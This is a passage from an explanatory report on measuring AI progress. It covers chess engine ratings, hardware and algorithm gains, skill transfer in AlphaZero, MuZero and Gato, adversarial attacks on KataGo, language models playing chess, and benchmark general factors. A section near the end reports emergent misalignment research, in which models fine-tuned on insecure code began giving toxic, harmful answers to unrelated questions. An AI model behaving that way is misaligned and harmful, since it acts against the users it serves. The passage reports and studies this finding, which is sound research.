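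Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov 4–2 in 1996 and won the second 3½–2½ in 1997. Its 58% score in the second match corresponds to a rating 58 points above Kasparov's, but six games are very few. If Kasparov had won the last game instead of losing it, the same calculation would have put Deep Blue 58 points below him.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* points out that Deep Blue's match against Kasparov did not show it to be the stronger player overall. *The Strongest Computer Chess Engines Over Time VideoGraphic* (2020), a popular history of engine ratings, estimates Deep Blue's rating from its games against Kasparov. Its figure for 1997 is therefore much less certain than its figures for engines that played hundreds of games.

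The longest consistent series of ratings comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which tests programs on standard hardware at tournament speed. AI Impacts reports that Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the SSDF list in 2006, the first rating above the human record, then Kasparov's 2851. By this measure, computers took about 49 years to get from beginner level past the best human. According to Our World in Data's *Chess ability of the best computers*, the human record has since risen to 2882, which is still below Rybka's rating.

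The date when engines overtook humans is less certain than it looks, because engine ratings come from games between programs and human ratings from games between people. A 50-point difference could easily come from how the two scales were aligned. Engines are clearly ahead now, though. Stockfish's developers estimated in January 2020 that version 11, running on a four-core processor with a thousandth of the human champion's thinking time, would play about as well as the champion.

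By December 2022, Stockfish 15 had 3574 points on the Swedish list, one point behind Lc0, an open-source engine that learned chess through self-play (*The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12*, 2022). A newer version of Lc0 was the first program to pass 3600, with 3610 points (*The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05*, 2023). From Rybka to this version of Lc0, the top rating rose 708 points in about 17 years, or roughly 42 points a year.

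Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, is the latest major version. Pohl's list has all the recent versions in one pool. He runs 3,000 games between each one and the newest release on identical computers, so faster hardware cannot contribute to the gains.

| Version | Release | Rating on Pohl's list | Gain over previous major version | Gain the developers announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 | June 2023 | 3811 | | Up to 50 |
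| Stockfish 17 | September 2024 | 3846 | 35 | Up to 46 |
| Stockfish 18 | January 2026 | 3875 | 29 | Up to 46 |
| Stockfish 19 | September 2026 | 3905 | 30 | Up to 44 |

The developers' figures are higher partly because "up to" refers to the most favourable test. Pohl's figures show a gain of about 30 points a year. That is slower than the Swedish average, but the two rates are not strictly comparable because the Swedish testers have also moved to faster computers.

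### Where the gains came from

Faster hardware lets an engine look further ahead in the same time. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* lists the speeds of one program, Stockfish 8, on home computers from different periods. The program examined about 1,000 positions a second on a 1989 machine and 71 million on a 2021 machine, so its speed doubled every two years on average.

Chess engine ratings have risen roughly linearly since the 1980s, even though computing power has grown exponentially. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy uses computer chess to illustrate sharply diminishing returns.

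Better search methods make engines stronger on the same hardware. Besides alpha-beta pruning, modern engines use riskier shortcuts. They sort the moves by how promising they look, search the first few to full depth and the rest less deeply, and search a move again at full depth if the shallower search suggests it is good. The engine sometimes misses a good move this way, but it can search much further along the lines that usually matter.

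The third source is evaluation. In 2020 Stockfish adopted a small neural network for scoring positions. One move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the engine can adjust its previous calculation instead of starting again, which suits a program that looks at millions of positions in a row. At first Stockfish used the network alongside its old handwritten rules, which its developers removed in version 16.1, in 2024. For Stockfish 19 they trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions, using scores from one of Lc0's networks, and added inputs that describe pairs of pawns.

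Automated testing is less visible than the other sources, but it made many of them usable. Volunteers lend the Stockfish project their computers, which play a proposed version against the current one, and the developers keep the change if the new version wins enough games. Most changes make very little difference on their own, so the tests need a very large number of games. Pohl's ratings have a margin of error of about 9 points after 3,000 games. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so a margin of 1 point would take 81 times as many, or about 240,000. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119* (2026) describes a separate service that plays 20,000 games between each development version and Stockfish 14, enough for a margin of 3 or 4 points.

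Together, these software gains are large. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second on its special hardware. In Pohl's tests, Stockfish 19 runs on a single processor core and examines about 500,000 a second, 400 times fewer. It would still almost certainly beat Deep Blue easily.

### Dividing the credit between hardware and algorithms

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace estimated that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware to past gains in fields including chess. On that estimate, hardware accounts for between half and two thirds of the gains.

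*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) matched records of performance with the computing power used in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. It measured computing power as the number of operations a processor can perform, because spending on computers is a poor guide to what they do. According to MIT CSAIL's *Q&A* with Thompson, computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement in these areas. Thompson, Ge and Manso also found that steady progress depended on exponential increases in computing power.

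Hardware and algorithms improved over the same years, so it is hard to tell from a historical comparison of this kind how much each contributed. An experiment can separate their effects by running an old program on a new computer.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* estimated how much of the progress between Stockfish 3, from 2013, and Stockfish 13, from 2021, came from faster hardware. Good home processors became about eight times faster over that period, and eight times the computing power raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points. The gap between the two versions was 379 points on the CCRL list, or 631 points when Stockfish versions played only each other, which tends to exaggerate gains. Dividing 189 by each gap, the paper concluded that hardware explained 30% to 50% of the progress.

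That conclusion probably overstates hardware's contribution. Banks notes that CCRL adjusts its playing times to a single reference processor, so the 379 points measure software alone, and the 189 points from hardware must be added to them. Hardware's share of the total is then 189 out of 568, or 33%. If the 631 points also came from games on equal hardware, as is usual in such tests, the other estimate falls to 23%.

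The same experiment can be used to estimate hardware's share of the progress without using ratings. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13, so eight years of software improvements were equivalent to five doublings of computing power. Faster hardware had added three more doublings. By this measure, hardware supplied three of the eight doublings, or about 38% of the progress.

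These studies cover different periods and tasks, so their results need not agree. The swap experiment is the best guide to recent chess on home computers, and in it software accounted for more of the improvement than hardware did. But hardware and software gains are not fully independent, because some software improvements exist only because computing became cheap. Developers could not practically have tested a one-point change over hundreds of thousands of games on the computers of 1989, or trained a network on billions of positions.

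### Did neural networks break the trend?

If a new idea can suddenly make a machine much better, the change from handwritten rules to neural networks is a natural place to look for a jump. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to improve fairly smoothly, discussed this with Cotra and Yudkowsky in September 2021. He asked Yudkowsky whether neural networks would show up as a noticeable jump on a graph of chess engine quality over time.

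Yudkowsky guessed that the curve would jump a bit for Deep Blue, level off, and jump again for DeepMind's programs. He added that he had no strong opinion about chess, and that DeepMind had aimed more for generality there than for raw strength. Christiano then shared the Swedish list. He thought its last point included only the first version of neural evaluation, and said he did not know the full effect either.

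For the earlier decades, the list supports Christiano. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* took the best program on the list at the end of each year and looked for sudden jumps, measured in years of ordinary progress. It found a roughly straight line with no jump of ten years or more. The only notable jump was equal to four years of progress and came in 2008, long before Stockfish had a neural network.

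Later evidence also suggests that the network had a modest effect. At the Swedish list's average of 42 points a year, a jump equal to ten years of progress would be about 420 points. Stockfish gained only 379 points on the CCRL list between versions 3 and 13, and that total includes seven years of other improvements as well as the adoption of the network. The comparison is rough because the lists have different pools, but a very large jump would be hard to reconcile with these figures. Progress did not speed up afterwards either. Stockfish 13 and Stockfish 15 had the same rating on the Swedish list in December 2022.

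The old approach was also still producing gains when the network arrived. In its developers' tests, Stockfish 11, which still used handwritten evaluation, was 150 Elo points stronger than the version that had lost to DeepMind's AlphaZero two years before.

Progress in Go was much less smooth than in chess. Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's self-taught Go program was about five or six years ahead of the earlier trend, then revised this to probably ten, which he admitted was a lot bigger. He explained that few people had worked on Go programs, so the first well-funded team had a lot of easy progress left to make. Chess had attracted much more effort. Yudkowsky suspected that people who like smooth graphs can always find an industry or unit of measurement that produces one. Christiano replied that the Go graph he had used was from 2014, before DeepMind's results.

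Chess is good evidence that a new method can enter a crowded field without much of a jump in performance. It is weaker evidence about AI in general, where people disagree about whether the next important step will resemble chess in 2020 or Go in 2016.

### The same input and output

The task has stayed the same in all this time. Bernstein's program took in a position and produced a move, and so does Stockfish 19. The developers call the new version a "drop-in replacement", meaning that a user can put it into an existing chess program without changing anything else. It also now prints an error message and shuts down if it receives an invalid position or command.

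The ratings are still useful for studying progress. They measure the rate of improvement, and in the swap experiment each doubling of computing power added about 63 points, at least for that engine and period. They also show that a field can take half a century to match the best human and then keep improving at a similar pace.

Every major version of Stockfish on Pohl's list is stronger than the one before, so we would expect a further gain whether or not AI posed a general danger. The likelihood ratio of such a gain is therefore close to 1.

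But chess ratings don't measure any ability other than chess. The Elo formula uses only the results of chess games, so a program that played exactly like Stockfish 19 and could also translate Finnish would have the same rating. Someone would have to test a program on other tasks to find out whether it had gained other skills.

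## Experiments on whether skill carries over to other tasks

Researchers call it *transfer* when training on one task makes a system better at another. Someone who learns Italian quickly because they already know Latin has benefited from transfer. A teaching method can work for several skills without any transfer between them. A cookery school might use the same method to train a baker and a butcher, but the baker still wouldn't know how to cut up a lamb.

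News about game-playing AI often confuses a learning method with the systems it produces. One method can produce systems for many tasks, even if each system can do only one of them. Anyone who wants to know whether AI is becoming broadly capable has to test both the methods and the trained systems, which requires different experiments.

### One method, three networks

In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied it to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own.

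AlphaZero uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error in which a score rewards success. It gets its practice from self-play, against copies of itself. Its neural network takes in a position and gives each move a probability, p, and the position a value, v, between −1 for an expected loss and +1 for an expected win. A search then tries out continuations, spends most of its effort on the promising ones, and picks a move. After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

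error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the actual result, π is the share of the search that went to each move, and the sum runs over all the moves. The first part shrinks as the network gets better at predicting who will win. The second shrinks as its first guess about the best move comes closer to what the search preferred. A better network then guides a better search, which gives the network better examples to learn from. (The full version adds a small penalty that keeps the network's numbers from growing too large.)

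The formula works for any two-player game whose rules a computer can apply and whose result it can score. Silver and colleagues used the same settings for all three games, except that they scaled the random noise that encourages exploration to the usual number of legal moves in each game. But they trained a separate network for each game, starting each one from random numbers.

| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Result over 100 games |
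|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish 8 | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo, a champion shogi program | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero after three days of training | 60 wins, 40 losses |

By the Elo formula, these scores correspond to leads of about 100, 400 and 70 points, each within its own game. The training times were short because DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. Nine hours on 5,000 chips is equivalent to about five years on a single chip.

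A Stockfish developer objected that in the chess match his program had too little memory, was given a fixed minute for every move, and was a year out of date. DeepMind later played 1,000 games under conditions closer to those of a tournament, and AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Its lead fell to about 52 Elo points, but it still won clearly.

AlphaZero's chess network cannot play Go, because a Go position does not fit its input. The chess network receives a stack of 119 grids of 8 by 8 squares and chooses among 4,672 possible moves, while the Go network receives 17 grids of 19 by 19 and chooses among 362.

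Silver and colleagues did not measure transfer. No network started shogi with training in chess, so their results don't show whether such a head start would have shortened the training. They did show that people needed to do much less work to get a strong program for a new game. Earlier chess and shogi programs depended on years of hand-tuning by experts, while DeepMind moved a method devised for Go to both games within a day of training time. That is evidence that the method works for more than one game, and it would have been just as strong if AlphaZero had only drawn its match with Stockfish.

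### MuZero and the missing rulebook

AlphaZero still needed the exact rules, because its search used them to work out the position each move would lead to. Few problems outside games come with exact rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) removed this requirement with MuZero, a program described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*.

MuZero has three learned parts. The first turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and any points the action would earn. The third estimates which moves are good and how the game will go. MuZero can look several moves ahead by applying the second part repeatedly, without being given the rules for what happens after each move. Training rewards only accurate predictions of points, good moves and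 results, so the hidden state does not have to resemble a board, and MuZero learns as much about the rules as it needs to choose moves.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tried the same method on 57 Atari video games from the 1970s and 1980s. On a scale where a human tester scores 100%, its median score was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for the previous best program. It outscored that program in 42 of the games.

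MuZero's method has limits even within games. It does not directly handle games such as poker, where players hide their cards. In Go, MuZero kept improving when given a hundred times more search time than in training, but in the Atari games, more search stopped helping after about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that its learned model of those games may have been less accurate.

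MuZero's method worked on a wider range of games than AlphaZero's but, like AlphaZero, it needed a new network for each game. The network trained on Ms. Pac-Man was no use at chess.

### One network for 604 tasks

DeepMind next trained a single network to do many tasks. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) described this network, Gato, in *A Generalist Agent*. It had 1.2 billion adjustable numbers and could play Atari games, caption images, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm.

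Gato works much like a language model. Its developers converted words, patches of images, button presses and the movements of robot joints into one long sequence of numbers, and trained the network to predict the next item. For the games and robot tasks, it learned to imitate recordings of specialist programs, most of which had learned a single task by trial and error. Testers usually gave it a recorded demonstration first to indicate which task to do. It reached at least half the specialist's score on more than 450 of 604 tasks.

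This trained system has a breadth that AlphaZero lacked, but it is less clear that the tasks helped each other. A network could have 604 skills without any of them affecting the others.

Reed and colleagues provide two ways to check whether skill carries over. First, they trained a network of the same design and size as Gato on only 51 Atari games. It beat the average human at 44 of them, while Gato did so at 23. The comparison is a little unfair to Gato, which spent only about a fifth of its training on Atari and had to learn all its other tasks with the same network. Its developers kept it small so it could control a robot in real time, and they expected a larger version to do better. Still, if the other tasks had taught Gato much about Atari, we would expect a smaller gap.

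In the second check, they left four tasks out of the training. They then fine-tuned smaller versions of Gato that had different training histories. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The baseline was a network with no earlier training.

| New task | Earlier training on everything | Earlier training on similar tasks only | Earlier training on images and text only |
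|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Best result | Second best | No benefit |
| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm | Best result | Close second | Worse than the baseline |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | No better than similar tasks only | Close to the maximum score | Some benefit |
| Atari boxing | No benefit | No benefit | No benefit |

Transfer seems to depend on how closely the new task resembles the training data. The 3D world looks enough like a photograph that practice at captioning images helps. The boxing game looks like nothing else in the data, and the untrained network seemed to do best at it. In the assembly task, training on images and text made the network worse at learning to use the arm, an effect researchers call negative transfer.

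Gato's most impressive result was on a real robot. All of its earlier stacking data showed red blocks being stacked on blue ones. After fine-tuning that included 500 demonstrations of a new task, stacking blue on green, it succeeded 60% of the time. A network that learned the new task from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts. This is clear evidence of transfer, but only between tasks that differed in the colours of the blocks. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), an outside review, judged that Gato "does not fully benefit from a shared framework", though it expected later models to do better.

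How a system acquired its range of skills affects how easily its developers can anticipate its abilities. If it has 604 skills because they trained it on 604 tasks, the list of tasks covers most of what it can do. They have to test for unexpected abilities when skills combine and carry over to tasks that aren't on the list.

### Gaps inside a single game

Skill can also fail to carry over from one position to another in the same game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) showed this with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

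Researchers trained an adversary by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could use the copy's network to predict KataGo's replies, but in the game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player. A game ends when both players pass, and the first adversary exploited this by getting KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

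A Go player could dismiss the first adversary's wins as a trick with the scoring rules, so Wang and colleagues blocked the trick and trained a second adversary, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions a move, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, it lost 36 games out of 50.

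Both adversaries lose to human amateurs. Elo ratings cannot describe the adversary, the amateur and KataGo together, because the adversary is good at beating KataGo despite being bad at Go in general. A score of 97.3% against KataGo would put the adversary about 620 points above it. An amateur who usually beats the adversary would be rated higher still, and should therefore beat KataGo in at least 97 games out of 100, but in reality KataGo beats professionals.

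People can learn the method too. One member of the team, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone handicap, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against another superhuman program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo, without training against either. Human players have since used the ring attack on several other programs. Programs from different teams appear to share the weakness, perhaps because they learned in similar ways.

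KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the attack was already under way. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that searched only 32 positions a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same version searching 4,096 positions a move. But the attack now took more computation, and they thought that giving KataGo much more of its new training might eventually make the attack infeasible.

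KataGo's rating described its results against the opponents it normally met. Although Go has simple, fixed rules and KataGo had played itself over a very long training run, it badly misjudged a kind of position that it hardly ever saw. Anyone who had used its record to forecast these games would have been wrong nearly every time. So a stronger engine's results are easier to predict only against ordinary opponents.

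Wang and colleagues point out that a similar failure in automated trading could be far more serious than a lost game. An owner who trusted a program because of its excellent average returns would be especially vulnerable to such a failure.

### How well language models play chess

Language models learn chess from the game records and chess books in their training text, and users can ask for a move the same way they ask for a recipe.

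In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament for eleven general-purpose models available in February 2026. Each pair played 40 games. The models received the position and the moves so far as text, and had to write a legal move without seeing a list of options. A model that failed four times in a row lost the game.

| Model | Rating in the tournament |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 |
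| o3 | 1009 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 |
| Grok 4 | 773 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 |

The organisers set the weakest model's rating to zero, so these numbers are not comparable with human ratings. But the gaps between models are large, and a lead of 1,325 points means an expected score of 99.95%.

Some models had trouble following the rules. The two Gemini models needed a second attempt at a move less than once in five games, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 regularly needed more than five extra attempts in a single game. In games with many such errors, most came later in the game, which Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute partly to memorised openings. A program like Stockfish never has this problem because the rules are built in.

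Two other papers place language models on scales that also include people. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), OpenAI's o3, on its low reasoning setting, was the only rated model to beat the average chess.com user, who is rated about 611. The results in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (October 2026) look much better, but its scale comes from another website, Lichess. The expected scores it reports imply ratings of about 2,070 for Sol and 2,200 for Gemini, both leading general-purpose models. Queen, a language model trained specially for chess, reached 2,697.

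The ratings do not show that general models gained 1,400 points in a year. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) reviewed 13 papers on chess language models and found that only five estimated a rating. Those five used different rating systems, and the paper concludes that their numbers cannot be fairly compared with each other or with those on chess websites. For example, *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) rates its own chess-trained model at 2630 and says this is better than about 90% of grandmasters. But on the Lichess scale, Queen's 2697 is below the median grandmaster's 2822. The same 2025 paper also cites a rating of about 1750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older general model than o3.

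Comparisons within one test are more reliable. Queen gained 915 points over seven rounds of chess training and finished more than 450 points ahead of the general models against the same set of engines. Specialised training evidently still makes a big difference to how well a language model plays chess. Queen was weaker than Leela, the chess engine in the test.

The general models' chess skill is more interesting than its level suggests, because the same systems can also write code and summarise contracts. But a chess rating doesn't show how a model acquired that skill. Developers seldom disclose how many chess games they included in the training data, or whether they trained a model on chess deliberately. A model that learned to play well from a few rulebooks would be a much more striking example of transfer than a model with the same rating that had been trained on ten million games.

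Being good at chess also didn't make a model good at poker. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had ten of the models play poker, GPT-5.2 won the most, about 47 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best of the ten at chess, lost about 15.

### Does playing games improve other reasoning?

Researchers can test transfer more directly by training a language model on games and then testing it on other tasks. In *SPIRAL* (2025), models played against themselves at noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck. The researchers then tested them on eight benchmarks, or fixed sets of reasoning tasks, which included problems from an American mathematics competition.

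According to *SPIRAL*, practising games through self-play improved the models' reasoning. Noughts and crosses, one of the games, contains no algebra, so an improvement in mathematics would mean that skill had carried over to a different kind of task. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned models to imitate 25,000 games played by another language model, Qwen3-32B. This also raised scores on several benchmarks, but self-play did better on all eight.

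The proposed explanation is that games teach habits of reasoning. The researchers looked for three such habits in 290 game records and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Working through a problem case by case appeared in 72% of the game records and 71% of the solutions, and looking for patterns appeared in 35% and 45%. Calculating expected values, a way of weighing up bets, appeared in 78% of the game records but 28% of the solutions, which makes sense because few mathematics problems involve a bet. These figures fit the explanation but don't prove it. A model may have worked case by case before it played any games, and a habit can be common in solutions without being the reason they are correct.

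A sceptic can also ask whether the model got better at mathematics or only at taking the test. Many experiments of this kind start from a *base model*, which has learned to continue text but has had little or no training in answering questions. Suppose such a model can solve 50 problems out of 100, but on 15 of those it rambles on or puts the answer where the marking program can't detect it, so it scores 35. A game in which every move must appear in a fixed format could teach it to give its answers properly, and its score would rise to 50 without any improvement in its mathematics.

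The comparison with imitation weakens this objection somewhat, because the models that copied recorded games also practised writing moves in a set form and gained less. But trial and error might teach the form better than copying does. A stricter control would train another copy of the model for just as long on a task with the same format but no strategy, such as repeating a move it has just read. People could also mark a sample of answers from before and after training by hand, ignoring the formatting.

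The choice of starting model also matters. If the model has seen a great deal of mathematics, almost any further training, including games, might bring out ability it already had. *SPIRAL* reports results for more than one kind of model, which helps. Until someone separates existing ability from skill the games created, the experiment is suggestive evidence that practice at games carries over to mathematics, but poor evidence of how much.

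### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) builds on an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models on examples of an assistant writing code with security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. Among the models they tried, the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

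Two controls support this result. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on secure code, the models did not give the harmful answers, so training on code was not enough to cause them. Models fine-tuned on insecure code also did not give them when the examples presented the code as educational. Flawed code is useful to a security class but not to someone who wants working software. The models seem to have learned from the apparent reason for writing the code as well as from the code itself.

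One explanation is that the training strengthened a general tendency to act against the user, and that insecure code was only one expression of it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes the effect as an erosion of safety alignment, the earlier training that makes a model helpful and discourages harmful answers. If erosion is all that happens, the fine-tuned model should behave roughly as it did before its safety training, so if it behaves worse than that, it must have learned something new from the insecure code.

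Whichever account is right, the training examples contained no toxic conversation for a reader to find. A developer might have checked the code the model wrote after fine-tuning without thinking to check its advice on other subjects. This problem cannot arise in a chess engine, which gives no advice on other subjects.

This experiment supports the claim that general systems can become unpredictable in ways that narrow software can't, even without any gain in ability. It also shows why training a model on a narrow set of examples is different from building a narrow program, since a small change to a general model can have effects well outside the area the developer meant to change.

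### What each design can establish

To show that skill transfers from one task to another, an experiment must change the training on the first task, measure performance on the second, and include a control that rules out other causes. Most of the famous experiments lack at least one of these elements, often because the researchers were asking a different question.

| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
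|---|---|---|
| The same method trains a new network for each task (AlphaZero, MuZero) | How many kinds of task the method can handle | Whether any trained network could use its skill elsewhere |
| One network trains on many tasks (Gato) | That one system can hold many skills | Whether the skills help each other |
| Networks with different histories learn a task that none has seen (Gato's four new tasks) | Which earlier training helped or did harm | Whether the pattern holds for other tasks and larger networks |
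| An opponent searches for weaknesses (KataGo) | That high average skill can have serious gaps | How often the gaps matter in ordinary use |
| A general model plays in a tournament | How well it plays against those opponents | Whether it learned to play from chess or from something else |
| A general model trains on one task and takes tests on others (*SPIRAL*, insecure code) | That training on one task changed results on another, if the controls are good | What happened on the tasks that nobody tested |

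A positive result is also easier to interpret than a negative one. One well-controlled case is enough to show that transfer can happen. But if a model trains on chess and then does no better at mathematics, poker or translation, it may still have changed at some other task, and a general model can attempt endlessly many. In the insecure-code experiment, the researchers found the change because they had asked the model about something other than code.

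## Measurements of progress across many tasks

Most people judge the breadth of AI systems from the benchmark scores that developers and outside testers publish for each new model. These scores are cruder evidence than transfer experiments and can't show what caused a gain, but they can show whether models that do better on one test usually do better on the others.

### One number for many tests

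Here are invented scores for four models on four tests.

| Model | Maths | Law | Coding | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33 | 38 | 19 | 50 | 35 |
| B | 36 | 51 | 35 | 58 | 45 |
| C | 62 | 74 | 44 | 80 | 65 |
| D | 69 | 77 | 62 | 92 | 75 |
| Average | 50 | 60 | 40 | 70 | 55 |

The models rank in the same order on every test, so someone who knew only the averages could guess each score fairly well. Model B's average is 10 points below the overall average of 55, and the average maths score is 50, so the guess for B in maths is 40. B's actual score is 36, which is 4 points lower.

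When we predict all 16 scores from one number per model, the squared errors add up to 134. When we instead predict each test's average for every model, they add up to 4,134. One number per model therefore accounts for about 97% of the variation.

Researchers do the same thing with factor analysis or principal component analysis, which give some tests more weight than others. When a single dimension accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests, they call it a *general factor*. The idea comes from research on human intelligence, where people who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on spatial puzzles.

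A chess engine would add a row to this table, with a score in a new chess column and blanks everywhere else. Fifty more engines would add fifty more rows but still fill only that column. A correlation requires two columns, so nobody can estimate a general factor for chess engines, however strong they become. A tester could split chess into openings, endgames and tactical puzzles, but any general factor found that way would cover only chess.

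### How strongly the scores move together

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, on 12 tests covering areas such as mathematics, medicine, history and everyday reasoning. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, where 0 means no relationship and 1 is a perfect match. The usual figure for people is 0.45 to 0.50.

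The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people. Ilić and Gignac calculated the 65.6% by estimating each test's loading, which measures how closely scores on that test follow the general factor. The square of a loading is the share of that test's variation that the factor accounts for, and 65.6% is the average of the squares for the 12 tests.

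Ilić and Gignac expected to find four narrower abilities beneath the general one. That model implied negative variances, which are impossible, so they explored the data and settled on a general factor plus one smaller factor for knowledge and reading. A model chosen after looking at the data tends to fit that data better than it would fit new data. The correlations, which are the more important result, don't depend on the choice of model.

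The tests were also rather alike. Nine of the 12 drew their questions from a single collection, and none measured spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac accept that this similarity may have inflated the general factor, but point out that even the verbal subtests of a standard human intelligence test correlate with one another at only 0.55 to 0.60.

Burnell and colleagues had earlier found three factors in language models' scores: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *ADELE technical blog* cites the two studies as conflicting results and attributes such conflicts to poorly chosen tests and models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that both studies found large positive correlations between scores. The studies disagree much less about whether scores rise together than about how to divide the correlations into factors.

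Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used this pattern in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. To learn how performance grows with computing power, researchers usually have to train several sizes of one model, because the rate differs between model families. Ruan and colleagues instead extracted a small number of capability measures from the published scores of many families. They then related computing power to those measures, and the measures to more complex abilities.

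In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran a principal component analysis on newer and harder tests. The largest component captured about half of the variation, and tests of science, programming, competition mathematics and game playing all had positive weights in it. Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, which may have made the scores look more orderly than they are. This figure and the earlier 65.6% come from different models, tests and methods, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the general factor has weakened.

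### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Developers rarely run every test on every model, and old tests become useless once the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to place models on one scale even if they have never taken the same test. They assume that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%.

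Suppose a model has a capability C of 2 and takes a test with a difficulty D of 1.5 and a slope α of 2. Then α(C − D) is 1 and the expected score is 73%. On a harder test, with a difficulty of 3 and the same slope, α(C − D) is −2 and the expected score is 12%. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

This is close to the Elo formula, with a test in place of one of the players. As with Elo, only differences matter, so Ho and colleagues had to set the zero point by giving one test a difficulty of 0. Models that have taken both an easy test and a hard one make the two tests' difficulties comparable, just as a player who competes in two clubs makes the clubs' ratings comparable.

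Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. The formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. These figures are somewhat inflated because the capability estimates were based on the same scores, but they are still high for a formula that gives each model a single number.

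The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) uses this method with new data and a more convenient scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The table shows some of the models that led the index at release, as Epoch AI listed them at the start of September 2026.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
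| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Fixed by definition |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year. The intervals for the last two models in the table overlap almost completely, so we can't tell from the index which is better.

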